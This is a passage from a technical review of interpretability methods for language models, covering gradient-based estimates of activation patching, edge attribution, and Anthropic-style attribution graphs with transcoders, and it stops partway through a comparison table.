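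| Task | Prompt and expected continuation | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, while patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG pass 0.8 but trail patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → a number above 41 | EAP-IG is about 0.1 ahead of EAP in small circuits |
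| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 ahead of EAP at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG does well |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | EAP is far behind EAP-IG, and the gap grows with size |

EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks. Hanna and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, though they did not compare against activation patching in those models. On IOI, which has the best-studied circuit of the six tasks, both EAP and EAP-IG fell well short of activation patching when the target score was the logit difference, but not when it was the KL divergence.

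On subject–verb agreement, EAP failed largely because it gave too low a score to one essential edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the procedure removed them, and at 100 and 200 edges nothing was left.

EAP-IG's estimates of patching effects had a large average error, only slightly smaller than EAP's. Its scores correlated better with the measured effects, at above 0.8 on every task. It ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP but was better at picking out the top 50 or so. The top edges matter more because a few essential edges can determine whether a circuit works, and the order of the thousands of unimportant ones makes no difference.

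These results used five steps, and three would have been enough, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 for input scores. Hanna and colleagues suggest that finding a good circuit doesn't require an accurate integral, and that matched prompts are closer together than a prompt and a vector of zeros. An even simpler method, which averages the gradients on just the original and counterfactual prompts, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

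These experiments also weaken Syed and colleagues' case for EAP. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0, and the equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 0.51. A method can therefore recover most of a known circuit and still miss something the behaviour depends on.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

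Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons attribution patching misses important components. In both cases, patching itself would show a clear effect, so a better estimate of that effect can fix the problem.

In the first case, an attention head attends to two positions, and the first position's score is higher by 7. The softmax gives that position a weight of 0.9991, where the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0009. If the counterfactual key lowers the score by 14, the linear estimate of the change in weight is −14 × 0.0009, or about −0.013. The weight actually falls to 0.0009, a change of −0.998.

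Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the counterfactual query or key. It then multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, the change of −0.998 is now exact, and only its effect on the rest of the network is an estimate. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

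The other problem is cancellation. A component's direct effect on the output can be partly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* deals with this using GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer. Blocking the layer that carries the −9.9 leaves an estimate of 10, so the component stands out. The method then combines the absolute values of all these estimates:

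$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\ell}\big| ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect. With 12 layers, the example gives one estimate of 10, one of 0 and ten of 0.1. The result is 11/11 = 1, which by coincidence is the true effect.

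Kramár and colleagues patched components in order of their estimated importance and counted how many runs it took to find the most important ones. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* found components that attribution patching had missed. On one set of prompts with Pythia 12B, most of AtP\*'s improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop found a few more components but required one backward pass per layer.

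The AtP\* paper also proposes checking for components the method still misses by patching random groups of the low-scoring ones. If patching these groups has little effect, the method is unlikely to have missed a component with a large effect. This tests the estimates on the model and prompts being studied without patching every component.

### Replacing the gradient with a propagation rule

RelP keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP, whose rules treat certain factors in the network as constants. A single neuron shows how this can give a better estimate. The activation function GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x=-1$, its output is −0.159.

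Suppose the counterfactual value of $x$ is 0, where the output is 0. The true change in output is +0.159. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.083, which has the wrong sign. LRP holds $\Phi(-1)=0.159$ constant and predicts 1 × 0.159, which is exact. If the counterfactual value is 1 instead, the true change is 1.00, the gradient predicts −0.17 and LRP predicts 0.32. LRP's prediction is no longer exact, but it is closer than the gradient's and has the right sign.

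Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts. The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured effects for four of their eight models. AP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | MLP outputs: AP | RelP | Attention outputs: AP | RelP | Residual stream: AP | RelP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
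| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The largest improvement is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. Attribution patching is especially unreliable for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which acts as an extension of the token embedding, and for the residual stream, where the patch is large and the normalisation step is far from linear. Holding the normalisation factor constant removes much of that error.

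For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in most models, and on GPT-2 small it was slightly better than RelP. RelP's correlations were much lower on Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the test. A correlation close to 1 on GPT-2 therefore doesn't guarantee good estimates on newer or larger models. In a test on circuits of learned features, RelP used a single backward pass to find circuits about as faithful as those IG found with ten steps.

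Researchers have to choose suitable propagation rules for each architecture. The models with gated MLPs needed the half-rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, and they suggest that a better treatment of it could improve the weakest results.

### Keeping the second-order term

Zhang and Wang take a more direct approach and restore the next term of the Taylor expansion. Their corrected estimate is

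$$\delta\cdot\nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

In the earlier example, where the score changes by $2t-t^2$, the first term is 2 and the second is −1. Their sum is 1, the true change. The full Hessian would be enormous, but the method uses only the product $H\delta$. A program can compute this product in two backward passes by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $\delta$ and differentiating the result.

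If a patch is large, the second-order term can overshoot. A multi-step version therefore divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each part. Under a smoothness assumption, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods' estimates with the measured effects of patching single heads. Their main metric is the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects across heads.

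| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Pythia 410M, IOI | Llama 3.1 8B, IOI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attribution patching | 18.07% | 22.34% | 19.78% |
| Second-order correction, one step | 12.00% | 47.48% | 8.42% |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 2.97% | 18.03% | 3.54% |
| Per-head IG, ten steps | 3.30% | 17.26% | Not run |
| GIM | 54.71% | 34.07% | 30.56% |

On GPT-2 small, the five-step correction removed most of the error and was slightly more accurate than per-head IG. For example, one head in layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect among the 144 heads, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Even the one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

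The results for Pythia 410M are harder to interpret. The one-step correction overshot badly, as expected for a large patch. Per-head IG should approach the true effects as the number of steps increases, but its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. On several factual prompts, every method, including per-head IG, had errors above 30%. Some of this error probably comes from a mismatch between the estimates and the patching measurements, which a better approximation could not remove. The GPT-2 comparison, where per-head IG came close to the measured effects, is more trustworthy.

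Zhang and Wang also argue that earlier corrections address the wrong source of error. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the target score as that neuron's input changes. The target score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction that used only the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Most of the error in attribution patching therefore arises in the layers after the patched component, so recomputing the softmax, as AtP\* does, doesn't correct it.

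The amount of compute the correction needs depends on how it is calculated. A single calculation shared by all components of Pythia 410M took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But a shared calculation mixes each head's own second-order term with cross terms for all the other heads. Isolating one head's term requires separate passes for that head, and patching the head directly would be exact and take less compute.

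The same issue affects Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size or sign. They propose correcting only the components with high scores, but computing the score already requires the product $H\delta$ that the correction uses. The score makes more sense as a guide to which components to patch.

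### When patching itself shows nothing

All the corrections so far are meant to match the effect of patching one component. Sometimes that effect is zero even though the component matters, so an accurate estimate is also zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), the retitled version of the GIM paper, shows that this can happen inside a single attention head.

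Suppose the head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Removing an attention score means lowering it until its weight becomes zero. The softmax then divides all the weight among the remaining positions.

| Attention scores removed | New weights | Output |
|---|---|---:|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
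| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either attention score alone leaves the output at 1, because the attention weight moves to a position with the same value, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The two scores act as an OR gate, like the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit.

The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If $s_k$ are the attention weights, $v_k$ the values and $a_j$ one of the attention scores, the derivative of the output $o$ is

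$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(v_j - v_k).$$

For the first score, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. A small increase in the first score adds weight to the first position and takes the same amount from the second, so the effects cancel. AtP\* doesn't help, because the output really is unchanged when the softmax is recomputed with one score removed.

Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models by examining the 1% of attention weights that mattered most. They found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose for similar contributions and non-negligible weights, but removing the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than expected from removing each one separately.

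GIM changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even.
- It treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as LRP does.
- It halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

The higher temperature is meant to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together. Suppose the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, so the third weight is small but not zero. At the normal temperature of 1, the derivative for the first score is about 0.0017. At GIM's temperature of 2, the third position gets more weight and the derivative rises to about 0.0095, which is still small but makes the first score easier to distinguish from scores that don't matter.

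The halving works like LRP's half-rule and stops gradient × input from counting the same product twice. The halving is exact only when both factors depend fully on the component, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a single head's output may affect one factor much more than the other.

GIM was tested on both tokens and internal connections. The token tests measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on seven models and six datasets. GIM beat IG in nearly all cases and AttnLRP in most. For Llama 3.2 3B on yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness was 0.72 for GIM, 0.70 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for IG.

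The new temperature adjustment contributed less to these results than the two changes borrowed from earlier methods. For Llama 3.2 1B on the same questions, comprehensiveness was 0.69 with all three changes. It fell to 0.36 without the constant normalisation factor and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the higher temperature. In some other cases, leaving the temperature unchanged improved results. The experiments show that attention self-repair exists, but they give weaker evidence that correcting for it accounts for GIM's success.

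To score edges, Edin and colleagues used GIM's modified gradients in EAP and tested the resulting circuits on the MIB benchmark. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM scored 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG on inputs, 1.30 for EAP-IG on activations and 0.93 for EAP. This measure is higher for circuits that produce a high target score, so leaving out components that lower the target score raises it. On MIB's other measure, which is better for circuits that stay close to the full model, GIM and EAP-IG did about equally well.

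### Single effects and joint effects

GIM's good results in these tests seem to contradict its error of 54.71% in Zhang and Wang's comparison, the highest of any method on that task. Much of the conflict comes from different standards of correctness. Zhang and Wang compare every score with the effect of patching one head while the other heads can compensate, whereas removal tests remove many tokens or edges at once.

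In the attention example, patching either of the first two attention scores alone has an effect of 0, while patching both together has an effect of 1. A method that attributes 0.5 to each is off by 0.5 on both when judged against single patches. But it ranks them above the third score, and removing the two highest-ranked scores lowers the output to 0. A method that attributes 0 to all three matches the single patches exactly but doesn't help in choosing which scores to remove.

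This may not explain all of GIM's error. The five heads in Zhang and Wang's measure are the ones with the largest single effects, so self-repair hasn't hidden their importance. GIM's changes to the gradients could also have put its scores on a different scale, but that would not explain why GIM identified the top five heads less reliably than attribution patching (75% average overlap, compared with 88%). In a smaller test on 20 prompts with Pythia 410M, GIM's error for attention heads was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching. The comparison therefore depends on the model and on which heads the measure includes.

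Edin and colleagues concede that GIM assumes a change always affects all interacting attention scores together, which may be false for a given prompt. A developer who wants to know what happens when one particular head is switched off needs the effect of changing that head alone, and GIM can be badly misleading in that case. The joint effect is more useful for finding every part that helps produce a behaviour, because it includes parts that can substitute for one another.

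A method's accuracy on single effects is also a poor guide to how well its circuits will perform. On GPT-2 small and IOI, the five-step second-order correction and GIM both scored 2.24 on MIB's first measure, even though their errors on single heads were 2.97% and 54.71% respectively. In Edin and colleagues' comparison on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, circuits built by patching every edge individually, without approximation, scored 1.21 on IOI and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, while GIM's circuits scored 2.02 and 2.47.

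## Tracing learned features with attribution graphs

Patching and its gradient estimates can show that a head or neuron matters, but they don't show what it represents. An attention head or MLP layer may take part in many unrelated behaviours, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks to find units that are easier to interpret, then apply attribution to those units.

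### Replacing neurons with learned features

Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane of their activations:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0),\qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The first neuron changes for all three concepts, so its activation alone is ambiguous. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions instead. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f_i$, then rebuilds $x$ from them:

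$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad x = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + c + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions $d_i$ come from training, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error term, the part of $x$ that the features don't reconstruct. Training minimises this error and penalises active features, so only a few are active on any token.

For the two neurons above, an SAE could compute each feature as $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i\cdot x)$. When only the first concept is present, $x = d_1$ and the features are 1, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. When the first two concepts occur together, $x = d_1 + d_2$ and the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstruction is then only $x/2$, and the other half of $x$ is error. Superposition works well when few concepts are present at once.

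An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network but not how the model computed them. An MLP full of polysemantic neurons may still lie between the features of one layer and those of the next. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in place of the neurons. Researchers name both SAE and transcoder features by reading texts that strongly activate them, so the names are interpretations and can be wrong.

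### Circuits made of features

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues used their version of IG for internal activations to score SAE features and build sparse feature circuits. To score an edge, they used gradients to estimate how much a change in the earlier feature affects the later one, and how much that in turn affects the target score. They also scored error terms, so a circuit can include important parts that nobody can interpret.

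They also tested whether the features' names were useful. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. They found the features that contributed most to its output, judged from example texts which ones related to gender, and ablated those. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, the edited classifier relied much less on gender and identified professions more accurately.

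A token attribution could have raised the same suspicion by giving "she" a high score. But deleting "she" changes only one biography and leaves other signs of gender, such as first names, while removing the features changes the classifier itself. Because the researchers chose the features by their meaning, without using balanced data to see which removals helped, the result is good evidence that the names given to the features described what they did.

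Finding a small circuit may not require an SAE. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output vector to represent neurons. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. With RelP in place of IG, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness when everything else was ablated, and the advantage of SAE features disappeared. Neurons also leave no error term. On their MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues likewise found SAE features no better than neurons for locating specific variables. A small circuit may still be hard to read, though, because each of its neurons may respond to several concepts.

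### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for explaining a model's next token on a single prompt. It doesn't need a counterfactual prompt. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate all the model's MLP layers.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features plus an error node, which holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's.
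3. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from that run.
4. Compute the edges between tokens, features, error nodes and output logits.
5. Prune the graph, then group features that play similar roles and label the groups.
6. Change the activations of these groups in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

**The transcoder.** Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path through Copenhagen features alone, while the cross-layer version used only features in the first layer. But if the original model builds up the concept over several layers, the shorter path misrepresents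 it. Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B.

**The edges.** After the third step, the new model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the only nonlinear functions left are the features' own activation functions. If $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from it to a later feature $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, then the edge and the later feature's total input are

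$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

This is gradient × activation, with attention and normalisation treated as constants, as in LRP. Because $h_t$ is linear in the earlier activations, a single gradient gives the exact effect, and IG with a zero baseline would give the same edge. Anthropic avoids EAP's errors by making the model linear first, but the resulting graph describes a modified model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that these exact effects exclude any influence a feature has on attention patterns.

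Exact edges don't show whether a feature needs all its inputs. Suppose a feature receives 2 from one group, 3 from another and −1 from an error node, for a total of 4, and passes this on only if it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, removing either group switches the feature off, since the total falls to 2 or 1. The feature would stay on in both cases if the threshold were 0.5. The edges are the same whichever threshold applies, so, as with token scores, only an intervention can show whether the feature needs both groups or just one of them.

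**Pruning.** A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the method takes their absolute values and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

If one feature supplies 0.4 of the input to a second feature, and the second supplies 0.5 of the input to the output, that path adds 0.2 to the first feature's influence on the output. Pruning by this influence typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. The calculation ignores signs, so two paths that cancel each other still count as influential.

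### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might reach this answer by first inferring that the state is Texas, or by using a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin.

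The graph contained evidence of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and the capital group then both activated features that promote "Austin". But the graph also had direct positive edges from the Dallas features to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labelled the features before intervening in the original model. The table gives the results.

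| Change in the original model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" features | "Say a capital" features weaken and "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" features | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" features and activate "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

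They found the California features by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In the last experiment, the prompt still contains "Dallas", and only the intermediate conclusion changes. The model then outputs the capital of the new state, as expected if it uses that conclusion to find the answer.

A token score could not supply this evidence, because "Dallas" could score highly whichever route the model used. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" would change the answer to "Sacramento" in either case. Haiku seems to use both routes, and the score for "Dallas" would add their contributions together, while the graph shows them as separate edges.

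The swap also has a weakness, because researchers choose how strongly to activate the new features, and strong enough activation might produce "Sacramento" by a route the model doesn't normally use. Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger activation, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest is because those features fit the circuit less naturally. The suppression experiments help address this weakness by showing that the Texas features depend on the Dallas features in the original model. None of the experiments measures how much of the normal answer depends on Texas and how much on the shortcut.

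Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary neurons. Small groups of these neurons map a city to its state, and steering them could change the answer. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically groups and describes the parts of a graph, shows how untidy such a circuit can be before people simplify it. For the Dallas question, it produced at least 45 groups in the same model. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas", which then had a probability of 93%. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" to 53%. Many of the other groups had labels about other states and hardly affected the answer.

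### A method of addition without a carry

Graphs can also suggest mechanisms that researchers hadn't thought to test. Mueller and colleagues' interchange experiments on addition had found little sign of a carried 1. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "36+59=" showed parallel routes in Haiku. One computes the last digit from 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95, the number of about the right size that ends in 5.

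When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments are stronger evidence for separate routes than for any exact rule for combining them. Ameisen and colleagues also say they mislabelled some features at first, even on this simple task. They thought a feature that detects "6 plus 9" detected any sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in the examples.

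### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these describe only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is subjective, but it is a good reason not to treat the Dallas example as typical.

One reason is that the features don't reproduce the model closely enough. The table describes Anthropic's largest transcoders for Haiku and for a smaller research model with 18 layers.

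| Measure | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---:|---:|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the 18-layer replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Error nodes make the outputs match again, but they have no incoming edges, so tracing back from the output stops at any error node. When Haiku refused a malware request that contained some scrambled words, almost every node on those words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

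Matching the original model's output on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the replacement model uses the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough to make the graphs useful for choosing experiments. They also made the same changes in both models. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

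The graphs also normally include only active features, so they can miss a feature that matters because something has switched it off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which features for familiar names suppress. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so the method sometimes needs counterfactual prompts.

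Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features, so using a larger transcoder to reduce the error can make the graph harder to read. Grouping features by hand helps but depends on the researcher's judgement.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether transcoders are the right replacement for MLPs. It found that many transcoder features closely resemble individual neurons. It also tested how well the whole replacement predicts the next token, which is a separate question from how well a transcoder reconstructs each MLP's output. On next-token prediction, the transcoders did substantially worse than every version that used a sparse selection of the model's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found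 the opposite with a cruder baseline that set weakly active neurons to zero, so the ranking may depend on how researchers make the neurons sparse.

### Attention patterns taken as given

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but the graph then doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph for this prediction has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that a head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older work on induction heads explained this better.

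The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the option labelled B, but it left out the step that identified 1945 as correct. Freezing attention would also hide the main effect of the S-inhibition heads on the IOI prompt.

In principle, attribution can also explain an attention score. Before the softmax, the score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of contributions from features, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features. With about 100 active features at each position, one head has about 10,000 terms for a single pair of positions, and several heads may contribute to the same behavior.

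*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of heads and positions to examine by training the model further so that most attention connections have no effect. On ten graphs for tasks including IOI, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original model. This makes it much easier to see which heads carry an edge, but the explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may move information differently.

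Two 2026 papers also extend attribution graphs to new questions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* replaces the logit with the output of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream. The graph shows which features led the model to represent that concept, even if the concept never appears in the answer. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* compares a base model with a version trained to reason, and its graphs contain only features for the difference between the two. It computes edges by propagating relevance through the base model's MLPs, so they include indirect effects that a direct edge would miss.

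### When the wording changes

If a feature represents a concept, it should usually stay active when someone expresses the concept in other words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before a target word, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. The table gives the average overlap across layers for three of their five models. Overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

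| Model | Features from | One synonym | All content words | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.79 means about 18. The 73% drop emphasised in the paper, which followed a single synonym substitution, comes from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the least stable case in the study. In most other cases, one synonym left most of the top features in place, while full paraphrases changed many more.

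Some of this change is correct, because a feature that detects a particular word should switch off when a synonym replaces it. Such features are common in early layers. GPT-2 also changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym edits, so its internal computation had changed too. The test ranks features by how active they are, not by how much they affect the output, so it doesn't measure how much an attribution graph would change. It does show that a monitor looking for a few named features could miss a reworded request. In Ladner and Althoff's example, a synonym replaces features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture.

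They also trained an SAE for GPT-2 to stay accurate on altered inputs. This lowered the upper bound they could prove on its reconstruction error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that a feature would survive every permitted change for only two or three of the top 20 features.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, which found that agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence of their accuracy, examined a different kind of edit. It trained small classifiers on 32,768 SAE features from one layer of GPT-2 small to recognise positive and negative film reviews. SHAP and IG then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. For a linear classifier, the two methods give identical scores.

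The researchers made 100 sentence pairs for each of two edits: adding a clause that expresses an opinion to a neutral sentence, and deleting the one word that carries the sentiment. They tested how well the scores identified the features whose activations had changed, measured as the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one (chance is 0.5). SHAP and IG reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.51 for deletions. SHAP scores computed for each sentence separately reached 0.52 for deletions.

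The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. Features that responded to the deleted word may also be inactive in the edited sentence, which would give them low scores.

Scores for individual features also predicted the effects of interventions poorly. With a small neural network as the classifier, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and IG, and neither method reliably predicted the direction of the effect. But the scores were for the added classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference between two words. A feature can matter to the classifier but not to GPT-2's preference, or the reverse, so these low correlations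 are weaker evidence against SHAP and IG than they would be if the scores and interventions had targeted the same output.

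## How the two families compare in faithfulness and stability

Published faithfulness scores for token attributions and for circuits can be similar without being comparable. Edin and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.70 for AttnLRP on yes-or-no questions, while Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits for IOI level off at a faithfulness of about 0.6. The first score comes from removing words and the second from ablating parts of the model, so the difference is no evidence that AttnLRP explains the model better. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) go further and argue that token and component methods have no common quantity to measure.

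### Experiments that include both

Direct comparisons are rare, and most leave out IG. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the standard measures for tokens, to attention heads. Higher scores are better on all the measures in this version. The study used GPT-2 small and only 50 IOI prompts to compare six heads selected by activation patching with six chosen by how they distribute their attention and six chosen at random.

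| How the six heads were chosen | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation patching | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

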